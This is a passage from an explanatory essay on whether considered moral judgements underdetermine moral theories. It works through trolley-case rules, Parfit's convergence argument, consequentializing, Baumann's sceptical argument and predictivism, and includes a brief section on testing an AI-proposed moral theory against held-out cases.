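# Underdetermination of Moral Theories by Intuitions, and Whether Novel Predictions Can Confirm One

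## What does it mean for moral judgements to leave the choice of theory open?

A moral theory is a set of general principles about which acts are right or wrong, and why. Utilitarianism, the best-known example, holds that an act is right when no alternative would bring about more well-being. Philosophers test moral theories largely against judgements about particular cases, real or invented. If a theory permits an act that nearly everyone finds monstrous on reflection, that counts against it. But several theories can fit the same judgements and differ on what makes them correct. The judgements then leave the choice of theory open. Philosophers call this underdetermination, a term they borrowed from the philosophy of science.

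Scientists who face such a tie look for new facts, and they often give extra credit to a theory that predicted a fact nobody had used in building it. It is much less clear whether a moral theory can earn credit this way.

### The evidence for a moral theory

In *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, Baumann picks out three large families of moral theory. These are Kantianism, which appeals to autonomy and to humanity as an end in itself; consequentialism, which appeals to outcomes; and contractualism, which appeals to what people would agree to. On the textbook picture, these families disagree about which acts are wrong and about what makes them wrong. These disagreements correspond to the two jobs Baumann gives a moral theory in *Scientific Underdetermination and the Analogy to Ethics*, the opening part of his book. A theory should yield the correct verdicts about cases, and it should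 also explain them, which a bare list of verdicts would not do.

An intuition is a judgement or seeming about a case or principle that a person has not inferred from a theory. Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, likens intuition to perception. An intuition can mislead, just as a straight stick looks bent in water, and a person can have an intuition without believing it. Bedke quotes the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who nevertheless held in 1930 that "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics", much as sense perceptions are the data of natural science.

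Most philosophers want something firmer than a first reaction. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, admitted only judgements that people make in good conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry explains that the person should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose by the answer. A considered verdict is a judgement about a case that someone reaches after reflection in such conditions. Unlike an intuition, it may rest on inference. A calm, informed and disinterested person can still be fully confident in a grossly mistaken verdict.

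Rawls's method for using this evidence is to adjust principles and verdicts to each other until they cohere, a state he called reflective equilibrium. Suppose someone holds that lying is always wrong, but also judges that she may lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. She can add an exception to the principle, or she can "bite the bullet" by keeping the principle and accepting that the lie would be wrong. In the version Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant psychology or economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls reflective equilibrium the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The method is awkward for anyone who wants to treat ethics like a science, because considered verdicts count as evidence, yet a good enough theory can persuade people to throw some of them out.

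### Ties between theories, in science and in ethics

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, gave underdetermination its classic statement in 1906. Baumann retells the argument in *Underdetermination in Science*. Duhem observed that nobody tests a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction, a physicist has to add assumptions, including a theory of how the measuring instruments work. If the prediction fails, the experiment shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The physicist may drop the hypothesis, or keep it and blame an instrument. Duhem also denied that an experiment could prove one theory by refuting its competitors, because nobody can be sure of having thought of all the competitors.

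In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's idea from physics to everything people believe. He pictured a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edge, which holds beliefs such as "there are brick houses on Elm Street". When experience conflicts with the web, the person has to change some belief, but the experience does not determine which one. Quine thought a person could keep any belief by changing enough of the others, even if that meant claiming to have hallucinated or revising the laws of logic.

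Two problems are relevant here, which the philosopher Kyle Stanford distinguishes in *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Underdetermination is holist when a failed test doesn't show which assumption is wrong, and contrastive when the same evidence supports rival theories equally or nearly equally.

Two theories can fit the same evidence equally well without being equally supported by it. Baumann discusses a creationist who holds that God made the earth in 4004 BC and arranged it to look far older. That story can entail every observation that geology entails, yet no scientist thinks the fossils support the two accounts equally. In many cases where theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists choose between them on other merits, such as simplicity. Whether moral philosophers may do the same is one of the main points in dispute.

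Baumann proposes that considered verdicts relate to moral theories roughly as observations relate to scientific ones. He credits Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2017) with the first explicit statement of the analogy. On his view, incompatible moral theories can account equally well for all our verdicts, even when everybody agrees on them. The theories must be incompatible to count as rivals, which two forecasts that differ only in using Celsius and Fahrenheit are not. Baumann's claim is separate from the claim that facts about the physical world do not settle moral questions, and from the complaint that moral theories are too vague to guide anyone.

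Underdetermination is transient if it lasts only until better evidence arrives, and permanent if no evidence, present or future, could settle which theory to accept. The cause of cholera was transiently underdetermined. Before the bacterium was discovered, the data did not establish whether the disease was caused by contagion, inhaling decomposing matter, or heredity. In ethics the evidence comes from cases, so underdetermination is transient if some new case could settle the choice between theories and permanent if no possible case could.

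### Three rules and four cases

Two verdicts that most people share are enough to create a transient tie. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) imagines a runaway trolley heading for five workmen. A bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one man instead. Thomson judges that the bystander may do this. She also imagines a surgeon who could save five dying patients by cutting up a healthy young man, against his will, for his organs. Everyone she asked said the surgeon may not do this. In both cases one person would die and five would live, so something else must explain why the verdicts differ, and there are at least three plausible explanations.

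One candidate is the rule that nobody may use a person as a means. To tell when this happens, Thomson asks whether the agent could still have saved the five if the one had gone out of existence just before the agent started. The bystander could have, but the surgeon could not, because he needs the one's organs. Thomson proposes being unable to save the five without the one only as a necessary condition for using someone. The example treats it as sufficient too, which gives the rule definite consequences.

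Another candidate is a ban on killing by personal force. The term comes from *Pushing Moral Buttons*, by the psychologists Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), which defines it as force that the agent's own muscles generate and that directly strikes the victim, through the hands or a rigid object such as a pole. The definition covers killing with a scalpel but not killing by diverting a trolley. Greene and colleagues meant to explain how people judge, not to recommend a moral principle, but a theorist could turn personal force into one.

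The last rule forbids creating a new threat. The bystander only turns a trolley that was going to kill somebody anyway, whereas the surgeon endangers a man who was in no danger. Greene and colleagues mention deflecting an existing threat among the factors proposed in earlier research.

All three rules permit the bystander to act and forbid the surgeon to, so those two verdicts fit all of them. We can decide between the rules using two more cases. In Thomson's loop variant, the side track curves round and rejoins the main line, so the trolley would come back and hit the five if the one man on the side track were not heavy enough to stop it. In a case that Greene and colleagues used, a workman with a heavy backpack stands on a footbridge over the line, and the agent can press a remote switch that opens a trapdoor and drops him in front of the trolley. His body and backpack will stop it, and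 he will die.

| Rule | Bystander's switch | Surgeon | Loop | Trapdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use a person as a means | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Do not kill by personal force | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Do not create a new threat | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |

In the loop, the agent needs the man's body, so the rule against using people forbids turning the trolley. The agent uses no muscular force on him and the trolley is already a threat, so the rules against personal force and new threats allow it. At the trapdoor, the agent again needs the man's body, so the rule against using people forbids opening it. The rule against personal force allows it because gravity and the trolley supply the force. The rule against new threats forbids it because the fall puts a safe man in danger. Each rule therefore fits exactly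 one pair of verdicts. If people on reflection forbade the loop and permitted the trapdoor, all three rules would fail.

Thomson thinks the agent may turn the trolley in the loop. She grants that some people feel more discomfort there than in the original case, but she cannot believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference. If she is right, the rule against using people is false as it stands. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, concedes that personal force and the distinction between means and side-effects, even together, do not explain why people judge the loop and the trapdoor differently. Of the three rules, only the one about new threats implies different verdicts in the two cases. This counts only slightly in its favour, because nobody checked that the participants' ratings were considered verdicts. Most of the ratings came from people whom the researchers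 had recruited in public places for three dollars, and each participant rated a single case.

The loop doesn't force a determined defender of the rule against using people to give it up either. The prediction that the rule forbids turning the trolley also relied on an assumption about what counts as using someone, and the defender can revise that assumption. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, examines a sophisticated attempt of this kind by the philosopher Frances Kamm. On her analysis, the trolley first threatens the five from one direction, and turning it creates a second problem, because it will now reach them from another. The man's body solves only the second problem. So the agent turns the trolley because it will hit the man, which Kamm distinguishes from turning it in order to hit him. Liao doubts both that her principle applies to the loop and that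 it is valid at all. Whoever is right, this is Duhem's problem again, because the defender can blame the failed prediction on the definition of "using", as a scientist can blame a measuring instrument. The new-threat rule leaves similar room for dispute, since a critic could insist that the old trolley, not a new threat, kills the man at the trapdoor.

New rivals are also easy to construct. For example, a rule could forbid using a person as a means except by redirecting an existing threat. This rule permits the switch and the loop and forbids the surgeon and the trapdoor, so it matches the new-threat rule on all four cases. The two rules disagree in a fifth case, where the only way to stop the trolley is to set off a rockslide that will also crush a man standing beside the track. The new-threat rule forbids the rockslide because the rocks are a new threat, while the amended rule allows it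 because the man is not used as a means. Someone can then amend a rule again to create another tie. Kyle Stanford calls this pattern recurrent underdetermination and argues that it has a long record in science, with evidence eliminating one competitor after another while some competitor always remains.

### A theory from a machine

Suppose an AI model's developers give it many considered moral judgements, and it proposes a theory with a short set of principles that fits them, perhaps principles that no philosopher has thought of. It is hard to see how anyone could check these principles. A proof would need moral premises, which are what people dispute, and no instrument can detect wrongness.

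Somebody then suggests testing the theory as scientists would, on novel cases, meaning cases whose verdicts played no part in building or adjusting it. Before the model starts work, its developers would set aside some cases. They would collect considered verdicts on those cases from people who have not seen the theory, and compare the verdicts with what the theory implies. In the small example, a model given only the verdicts on the bystander and the surgeon might return any of the three rules. The loop and the trapdoor would then be novel cases, and the model's rule might imply the right or wrong verdicts on them.

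At least one AI developer already describes intuitions as a kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its AI model Claude, asks Claude to take moral intuitions seriously "as data points even when they resist systematic justification", and likens ethics to open questions in physics and mathematics. It also raises the possibility that Claude's understanding of ethics will one day exceed that of humans. People would then most want a way to test a moral theory Claude proposed, and would find it hardest to judge the theory by reading it.

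The test may be unable to confirm one theory over its rivals, for two reasons. First, two theories may agree about what is right, wrong or permitted in every possible case, in which case no verdict could decide between them, even if one of them predicted every verdict correctly. Second, the test may be circular. It measures a theory against what people conclude after reflection, and their reflection may already draw on the principles that the model extracted from earlier verdicts. Correct predictions might then show only that the model had learned how these people think.

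## Can two moral theories agree about every case and still be rivals?

The loop and trapdoor cases could separate the three rules about killing because the rules gave different verdicts on them. Marius Baumann, a philosopher at the University of Munich, argues that some moral theories give the same verdict on every case but are still rivals, because they give incompatible accounts of what makes acts wrong. Theories whose verdicts match on every possible case are called deontically equivalent. In *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (2018), Baumann argued that the British philosopher Derek Parfit had unintentionally produced an example. Baumann's 2025 book adds two general methods for constructing more.

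### Parfit's three theories

People who have thought hard about ethics for decades still disagree, and some philosophers conclude that there is no moral truth for them to find. Parfit answered in *On What Matters* (2011) that the disagreement is shallower than it looks. He rebuilt three traditions in what he considered their best form and argued that all three lead to the same principles. Baumann, in *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, sets out the theories roughly as follows:

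- Kantian: an act is right because it follows from principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.
- Contractualist, after the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon: an act is right because some principle that nobody could reasonably reject allows it.
- Rule-consequentialist: an act is right because it follows from the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best.

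Parfit connects the three theories through an argument about reasons. He holds that everyone, even people who would do better under other principles, has sufficient reason to will the principles with the best results, and that there is no other set everyone could rationally will. The Kantian and rule-consequentialist principles are therefore the same. He adds that nobody could reasonably reject these principles, because somebody would have a stronger objection to any alternative. The three theories therefore share their working principles about killing, promising and so on, and every verdict follows from those principles. They differ only in how they explain why these principles are right.

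Parfit thought Kantian ethics, rule consequentialism and Scanlon's contractualism could merge into one "Triple Theory". Baumann, in *Looking Back and Ahead*, holds that they were rivals, since it would otherwise be hard to see why so many philosophers treated them that way. One person may think a lie is wrong because the best set of rules forbids it, while another thinks it is wrong because nobody could reasonably reject a principle against it. They contradict each other about why the lie is wrong, even if they agree about which lies are wrong.

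The example depends on Parfit's argument, and many philosophers reject parts of it. Parfit allowed that he might not have found the best versions of the theories. He could only partly reconcile his principles with act-consequentialism, which judges each act by its own results, and he left virtue ethics out of his three theories. He also classed his Kantian formula as a form of contractualism, so its agreement with Scanlon's contractualism is less surprising.

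It is also only one example. A single tie between two theories in chemistry would worry few philosophers of science, since it would not affect physics or biology. Baumann replies that a chemical theory covers only chemistry, whereas most moral theories are meant to cover nearly everything a person might do. If the best moral theory has even one rival of this kind, the tie extends to the whole subject.

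### Copying another theory's verdicts

Philosophers can also build a second theory to match an existing one. In 1993 James Dreier described a method, called consequentializing, for constructing a consequentialist counterpart to any plausible non-consequentialist theory. It treats whatever features of an act the original theory considers relevant as consequences of the act. Douglas Portmore, one of the method's main defenders, holds that it works for any remotely plausible theory and that the counterpart gives the same verdicts as the original in every possible world.

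In *Going Algorithmic*, Baumann divides the recipe into two moves. A case about promises illustrates them. Suppose a theory forbids people to break a promise even when breaking it would prevent others from breaking more promises. Ana has made a promise, and if she breaks it, Ben will keep two that he would otherwise break. The theory requires Ana to keep hers. If their roles are reversed, the theory requires Ben to keep his.

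The consequentializer first counts as part of the outcome everything that would be the case if Ana acted, including the fact that she has broken a promise. Ordinarily a consequentialist would look at what the breach causes, such as disappointment or a loss of trust. The broader view has a precedent in the British philosopher G. E. Moore, who described consequences in much the same way in 1942. But it doesn't yet give the right verdict. If every breach is equally bad, one breach is better than two, and Ana should break her promise.

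Making Ana's promises weigh more than Ben's doesn't help. Ana would then have to keep her promise, but in the mirror case Ben would have to break his to protect her weightier ones. No single ranking of outcomes gives the right answer for both of them.

The second move is therefore to give each person a separate ranking. In both Ana's ranking and Ben's, the person's own breach is worse than two by the other. The numbers in the table are invented measures of badness. In each bracket, the first number is how bad the outcome is if the person breaks the promise, and the second is how bad it is if the person keeps it.

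| How bad each breach is | Ana should | Ben should |
|---|---|---|
| Every breach counts 1 | break (1 against 2) | break (1 against 2) |
| Ana's count 3 and Ben's count 1, for everyone | keep (3 against 2) | break (1 against 6) |
| A person's own count 3, other people's count 1 | keep (3 against 2) | keep (3 against 2) |

Only the last row matches the original theory. Matching a stricter theory requires more adjustment to the ranking. If Ana may not break her promise even to prevent a thousand breaches by others, her own breach must rank as worse than any number of theirs. If she may not break it to prevent several later breaches of her own, the ranking must also depend on when she acts. Baumann grants that nobody has yet shown that the recipe can handle every such feature.

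"Better relative to Ana" differs from "better for Ana", since keeping the promise may be better relative to her even if it makes her miserable. Dreier compares this to a chess player judging a move to be good. The player means that the move is good from their position in the game. They don't mean that the opponent should welcome it, and they need not expect it to make them happier.

Both theories now imply that Ana should keep her promise. Breaking it would be wrong on the original theory because she gave her word, and on the twin because the outcome would rank lower from her standpoint.

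Deontologizing goes in the opposite direction, turning a consequentialist theory into a deontological one (a theory of duties and prohibitions) with the same verdicts. Philosophers have worked on it much less, and Baumann assembles a method from several suggestions. Benjamin Sachs proposed in 2010 to list a "do" or a "don't" for each verdict of the original theory, so if the original forbids killing Jones, the list includes "don't kill Jones". Shelly Kagan had earlier dismissed a similar construction as a shopping list.

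A list doesn't explain anything, so the deontologizer then adds an explanation. Portmore shows how to do this with utilitarianism and the Kantian principle that people must treat humanity as an end in itself. The deontologizer claims that people follow this principle exactly when they maximize total utility, giving equal consideration to everyone's interests. The new theory requires the same acts as utilitarianism, but on the grounds that doing anything else would fail to respect humanity.

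The deontologizer can make the list shorter and more like a theory. If the original theory never permits torture for its own sake, a single prohibition can replace the separate entries about it. For acts like lying, which the original sometimes requires, the deontologizer can borrow W. D. Ross's idea of duties that other duties can outweigh. This requires a second set of rules about which duty outweighs which, and that set can grow very long.

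### Ties that no new case can break

No case can favor one of Parfit's three theories over the others, because they derive all their verdicts from the same principles. If people on reflection rejected what those principles imply about a novel case, that would count against all three. Baumann points out that none of the theories can therefore make a novel prediction about which acts are right or wrong that the other two cannot also make.

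A consequentialized twin is just as hard to separate from the original theory, because its builder has copied the features that the original treats as relevant, not just its past verdicts. Baumann imagines people someday having to decide how to treat a conscious artificial intelligence. If the original theory applies to such a being at all, it does so through principles it already contains. Suppose the original forbids breaking promises to anything conscious. The twin already ranks outcomes that include such a breach as worse, so it forbids the same acts.

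The shopping list gives no verdict on the case of the conscious machine, because its entries cover only particular acts that the consequentialist theory has already judged. The consequentialist theory can still reach a verdict if its account of the good applies to the consequences. A more refined list, with general duties and rules for weighing them, might also give a verdict, but it could be the wrong one, since its author set the weights with older cases in mind. The author could add a default instruction for unforeseen cases, such as flipping a coin, but the result might not match the consequentialist's answer.

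In principle, someone who knew the consequentialist theory's verdict on every possible case could list them all and make the tie permanent. Since nobody knows that much, a real deontologizer can only add each new verdict after it appears, which restores the tie until the next unexpected verdict. Baumann compares this with Kyle Stanford's recurrent underdetermination.

A machine's theory can be tested on cases set aside in advance (a held-out test). The list would fail such a test, because its author could not add the missing entries in time. But the test would not distinguish Parfit's theories from one another, or a theory from its consequentialized twin. Even if a machine's principles matched every held-out verdict, a philosopher could afterwards write a twin that matched them too. Whether coming second should count against the twin depends on why prediction deserves credit.

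### Are the copies serious theories?

Many philosophers feel that something is wrong with winning an argument by applying a recipe. Robert Nozick, the American political philosopher, called a similar manoeuvre gimmicky in 1974, and philosophers still use the word. A similar suspicion arises in science. André Kukla devised a recipe that gives any scientific theory a rival, according to which the theory holds whenever somebody is observing and the universe obeys different laws at all other times. No scientist would bother with this rival, even though no observation could refute it.

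Baumann thinks the moral recipes are more credible than Kukla's. Kukla admits that his theories are bizarre, whereas many consequentializers believe theirs and consider them at least as attractive as the traditional ones. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher John Broome had already argued for rankings that depend on the agent, for independent reasons. Kukla also invented his recipe to prove that scientific theories are underdetermined, but nobody invented consequentializing to prove this about moral theories.

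A more specific complaint is that the copies are parasitic. The philosophers of science Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin raised this objection to recipes like Kukla's, which produce theories that borrow all their predictions and explanations from the theory they copy. Paul Hurley makes the same objection to consequentializing. He argues that the ranking of outcomes need not explain anything in the new theory and can be an "explanatory fifth wheel". In the example, the builder used the original theory to find out what Ana should do, then arranged the ranking to fit.

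Baumann replies that this describes how the builder arrived at the theory, and that somebody could have arrived at it another way. Portmore suggests that a person could bring her own judgements about which outcomes are better and which acts are right into reflective equilibrium, without needing to look at a rival theory.

This answers only part of the objection. Hurley also objects to the order of explanation within the theory. If the only reason to rank Ana's breach so low is that she must not break her promise, then the ranking cannot explain why she must not, no matter who first thought of it. Portmore's method helps only if people have some independent understanding of how bad outcomes are relative to an agent. The American philosopher Mark Schroeder doubts that they do, saying he understands "good" and "good for", but not "good relative to". Baumann concludes that the recipes are not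 refuted, but that hard-won examples like Parfit's carry more weight. Parfit used no recipe and argued for each theory on its merits.

It would also be a strange coincidence if three theories that disagree about what makes acts wrong agreed about every act. Baumann offers two explanations, which he describes as little more than guesses. One is that philosophers have spent generations repairing their theories after counterexamples. For example, a critic points out that utilitarianism would permit a judge to convict an innocent man to prevent a riot, and the consequentialist answers by adding rights to the list of things that make outcomes good. Deontologists have mostly given up absolute rules that required people to keep a promise however terrible the results. The other explanation is reflective equilibrium, which encourages everyone to start from similar considered verdicts and to give them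 up reluctantly.

Both explanations involve accommodation, which means adjusting a theory to fit evidence already in hand. If Baumann is right, the theories agree largely because their defenders fitted them to the same verdicts. In that case, their agreement is weak evidence that the verdicts are correct, just as matching answers from three students who copied one answer sheet are weak evidence that the answers are correct.

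### One theory in two notations?

Dreier argued in 2011 that a theory and its consequentialized twin are notational variants, like the forecasts in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so his recipe does not produce rivals. He reasons that calling an outcome good, as he understands it, says hardly anything beyond how the outcome bears on what to choose. Ranking Ana's breach at the bottom of her list would then just be a roundabout way of forbidding it, and there would be no disagreement between the two theories.

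Dietrich and List take the opposite view in their 2017 paper. They describe a moral theory by its reasons, meaning the properties it treats as relevant to a choice and how it weighs them. Two theories can select the same acts for different reasons, so we can treat them as equivalent only if we ask how to act and not why.

Dietrich and List say little about why the two sets of reasons are incompatible. Baumann argues that explanation runs in only one direction, even when a correlation runs in both. Suppose that in every possible world, an act treats people as ends exactly when its outcome ranks highest. The Kantian still holds that the act is right because it treats people as ends, and the consequentialist holds that it is right because of its outcome.

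He borrows an example from the philosopher S. Andrew Schroeder. Frances Kamm, whose defence of a rule against using people came up in the loop case, explains the prohibition on killing by the inviolability of persons, a status that nobody's actions can give or take away. A consequentialized version of her theory instead treats violations as very bad. The two explanations refer to different things, because violations are events that actions can cause or prevent.

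Dreier can reply that the recipe also works on explanations, by counting having disrespected someone as one more bad feature of the outcome. Baumann thinks this just repeats the claim that only a moral theory's verdicts matter. Dreier concedes that most people find that claim even harder to accept than the claim that every theory has a twin.

In *Skeptical Repercussions*, Baumann adds an argument about meaning that resembles Quine's proposal for dissolving ties between scientific theories. If someone swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new book seems to contradict the old one but only uses the words differently. This is plausible for "electron", which people understand only through physics. But people had some idea of a good outcome before they learned any moral theory, and a critic can appeal to that idea when she denies that Ana's one breach is worse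 than two by Ben.

Dreier's reading is most plausible when the consequentialist counterpart of a theory relies on a stretched sense of "consequence". It is much less plausible when a utilitarian theory is recast as a deontological one, because the new version can use a standard Kantian explanation and the original a standard utilitarian one. To treat these as one theory in two notations, Dreier has to say that Kantians and utilitarians were never disagreeing about what makes acts right.

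### What else could break the tie?

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists sometimes choose between them by theoretical virtues such as simplicity. Whether these virtues are a sign of truth is disputed. Even if they are, they can settle the choice only if they favour one of the theories.

Baumann compares the theoretical virtues of the three theories in Parfit's case, and apparently none is better than the others. The theories contain the same working principles, so none has fewer of them, and the explanations they add for those principles are about equally simple. None seems inconsistent, and none is more fruitful in the sense of yielding more novel predictions.

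Baumann also considers merits specific to ethics. Consequentialists argue that it could hardly be wrong to do whatever has the best outcome. This supports act-consequentialism but not Parfit's rule-consequentialism, which sometimes forbids the act with the best outcome because the best rules forbid it. Deontologists can answer that their theories don't need strange claims about value, such as that a person's own killings are far worse than anybody else's. That gives them an advantage over a consequentialized twin, which needs such claims, but not over Parfit's theory, which doesn't. Baumann calls his assessment an informed guess, since there may be merits he has not considered. But philosophers have long compared these traditions without finding one that persuades the other side.

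He thinks the answer depends on which two theories agree about every case. A theory often loses its merits when someone changes it to match another theory's verdicts. Hedonistic utilitarianism, for example, is simple because only pleasure and pain count, but a version that has to count promises, rights and who did what to whom is no longer simple.

### An argument for suspending belief

Parfit hoped that agreement between theories would strengthen the case for moral truth. Baumann drew nearly the opposite lesson in a 2022 paper, and his book develops the argument. He adapts it from a well-known argument against taking scientific theories to be true:

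1. Even the best moral theories have deontically equivalent rivals.
2. Some of those rivals are equally believable.
3. Faced with two equally believable rivals, a person should withhold belief from both.
4. So people should withhold belief from even the best moral theories.

The first premise depends on Parfit's argument or one of the recipes succeeding. Since a moral theory is supposed to cover the whole of morality, the sceptic needs only one rival to the best theory, whereas a sceptic about science would need hundreds of examples from different fields. But nobody knows which moral theory is best, and Baumann admits that this leaves a big "if" about whether it has such a rival.

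The obvious reply to the second premise is that theoretical virtues make one rival more believable. Baumann offers the sceptic two incompatible answers. One accepts that virtues can be evidence but denies that they decide this case, because different virtues favour different theories and there is no agreed way to weigh them. The other denies that virtues are evidence of truth at all. He prefers the first because it is less drastic and easier to defend, since the sceptic has to establish only one tie between theories.

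Another way to resist the premise is to appeal to intuitions about explanations. Some people find it plain on reflection that killing is wrong because of what it does to the victim, not because of where the resulting world comes in the killer's ranking. If such intuitions count as evidence alongside verdicts about cases, two theories with identical verdicts may not be equally believable. Baumann objects that someone who claims to know the right explanation directly has equally competent colleagues who disagree, can point to no overall advantage in her explanation, and could never be shown wrong by any verdict. These are good reasons for modesty, but less clearly reasons to give the intuition no weight, especially for anyone who already counts intuitions about cases despite disagreement.

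The third premise belongs to a wider debate about what to do when equally informed and careful people disagree. Some philosophers think a person may stick to her view. Baumann replies with an argument from the philosopher Crispin Wright. In science, one researcher may know something that others can never find out, because she was in the right place or had a better instrument. No similar advantage seems to give one moral philosopher access to facts that others can't reach. A person can sometimes explain a moral disagreement by saying that her opponents start from false principles, but here the two sides disagree about the fundamental explanations themselves.

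Another objection is that people ought to make up their own minds about morality, and so should not defer to those who disagree. Baumann answers that this may hold for decisions about what to do, but that it has much less force when everyone accepts that an act is wrong and the disagreement is about why.

### Getting by on verdicts

Someone who accepts the argument might still believe the verdicts. In *A New Position in Metaethics*, Baumann develops this possibility into a position he calls constructive deonticism, modeled on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. Van Fraassen holds that science aims at theories that are correct about everything observable. A physicist who accepts a theory about electrons needs to believe what it implies about instrument readings, but can remain agnostic about whether electrons exist. Similarly, in constructive deonticism, a person who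 accepts a moral theory needs to believe only that its verdicts are correct, and can remain agnostic about its explanation of them.

She can also switch theories to suit the problem. The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen recommends consequentialism for climate policy, which involves large numbers and uncertain results, and contractualism for small matters such as broken promises. Baumann's example is a human rights lawyer who wants the law to protect some further need. She may believe that the need deserves protection and that the language of rights is the best way to secure it, without having an opinion about whether human rights exist.

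Baumann says he is torn about whether to accept this position. In *Skepticism and a New Metaethical Position*, the introduction to this part of the book, he warns that it is much more speculative than what came before. He worries most that doubt about the explanations may lead to doubt about the verdicts. Many people trust a verdict partly because a plausible principle supports it, and if they should no longer believe the principle, they lose that support. If the verdicts become doubtful too, the argument undermines itself, because it began by treating verdicts as the evidence that fails to decide between theories. Baumann's best answer is that people have good reason to believe many verdicts without any theory, but he leaves the defence of that claim for later work.

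A permanent tie between two theories matters little to a hospital ethics committee that only needs correct verdicts, because it will treat its patients the same way whichever theory it follows. Baumann accepts that, for purely practical purposes, it may not matter which theory is true, and that the committee could choose the one that does most to get people to act well, which is for psychologists to determine. The tie matters more to moral philosophers, because they can no longer justify their interest in explanations by saying that the right explanation leads to better decisions.

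Two theories can agree about what someone should do but disagree about whether doing it is wrong. The political philosopher Michael Walzer discussed a president who must decide whether to torture a captured terrorist to prevent a series of attacks. Some philosophers think the president should order the torture and would still be doing wrong. Consequentialists who agree that he should order it deny that he would be doing wrong. These views are therefore not deontically equivalent, and the difference could affect whether he owes anyone an apology.

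The committee also has to know that the two theories will always agree, and a run of matching verdicts cannot establish that. The three rules about killing agreed on the bystander and the surgeon, so anyone who considered only those cases could have mistaken the rules for equivalents. With Parfit's theories, we can tell from their structure that they will never diverge. A committee that has only two sets of principles and a record of their agreement can't rule out that they will differ on the next patient.

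## Why might a successful prediction count for more than a good fit?

In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight and found that similar chemical properties recurred at regular intervals. To keep similar elements together he had to leave gaps in his table, which he concluded belonged to undiscovered elements. Over the next two years he predicted the properties of these elements from those of their neighbours. The one below aluminium, which he named eka-aluminium, would have an atomic weight of about 68 and be about six times as dense as water.

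In 1875 the French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium, a metal that fitted this description except in its density, which he put at 4.7 times that of water. Mendeleev suggested that he measure it again, and this time he got 5.9. Chemists found two more of the missing elements over the next eleven years.

| Mendeleev's name | Atomic weight he predicted | Element | Discovered | Modern atomic weight |
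|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-aluminium | 68 | gallium | 1875 | 69.7 |
| Eka-boron | 44 | scandium | 1879 | 45.0 |
| Eka-silicon | 72 | germanium | 1886 | 72.6 |

Mendeleev's periodic table accommodated dozens of elements he already knew about when he drew it up, but it predicted gallium, which nobody had found yet. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. The British philosopher William Whewell argued in the 1840s that a theory could not predict a surprising result correctly by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

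The history of chemistry does not settle the argument. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, point out that some of Mendeleev's predictions were wrong, and that it is still unclear how much the correct ones persuaded other chemists. His table also made sense of much of what they already knew, and it is hard to separate the effect of that from the effect of the predictions.

### What counts as novel

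The simplest view is that a prediction is novel if nobody knew the fact when the theory was constructed. Mendeleev's prediction of gallium was novel in this sense. But it is hard to justify making a theory's support depend on when a fact was discovered. By 1915, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory implies. Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right figure that year, and many physicists and philosophers count this among its great successes.

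The philosopher Elie Zahar therefore proposed in 1973 that a fact can be novel for a theory if the theory's author did not use the fact to build it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls this use-novelty. Zahar argued that Mercury's orbit qualified because Einstein had not built general relativity to fit it. Cases that an AI developer holds back from a model are novel in this sense too, even if philosophers have discussed them for years.

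John Worrall, who developed the idea with Zahar, found support for it in the reception of Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light. Fresnel entered the theory for a French Academy prize, which he won in 1819. One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot in the centre of a disc's shadow. This seemed absurd, but an experiment revealed the spot. Schindler reports in *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* that Worrall found no sign in the Academy's records that the spot impressed the judges more than Fresnel's explanation of diffraction patterns that physicists had known for decades.

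A practical drawback of use-novelty is that other scientists may not know which facts a theorist used. Schindler argues that dates therefore still matter somewhat, since nobody can tailor a theory to a fact that nobody knows. In his later work, Worrall instead asks whether the theorist needed the fact to build the theory, whatever she had in mind. She needed it if the theory contains an adjustable quantity, or free parameter, that she could set only by looking at the fact.

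Alan Musgrave instead counted a fact as a novel prediction of a theory if the best rival theory does not also imply it. Mercury's orbit passes this test because Newton's theory, without special additions, gives the wrong figure. None of the verdicts of Parfit's three moral theories pass, because the theories agree about every case. In the trolley example, a verdict that the agent may turn the trolley in the loop would be novel relative to the rule against using people, but not relative to the other two rules.

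### Progress and degeneration

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos used novel predictions to judge whole lines of research, which he called research programmes. According to *Imre Lakatos* (Allan, 2016), each programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they may change when a prediction fails. A change is theoretically progressive if the revised theory predicts some new and unexpected fact, and the programme is empirically progressive if at least some of these predictions come true. A programme is degenerating if its supporters keep changing assumptions to accommodate failures without making such predictions. To replace a rival, a programme must be progressive while the rival is degenerating, and must also explain what the rival successfully predicted.

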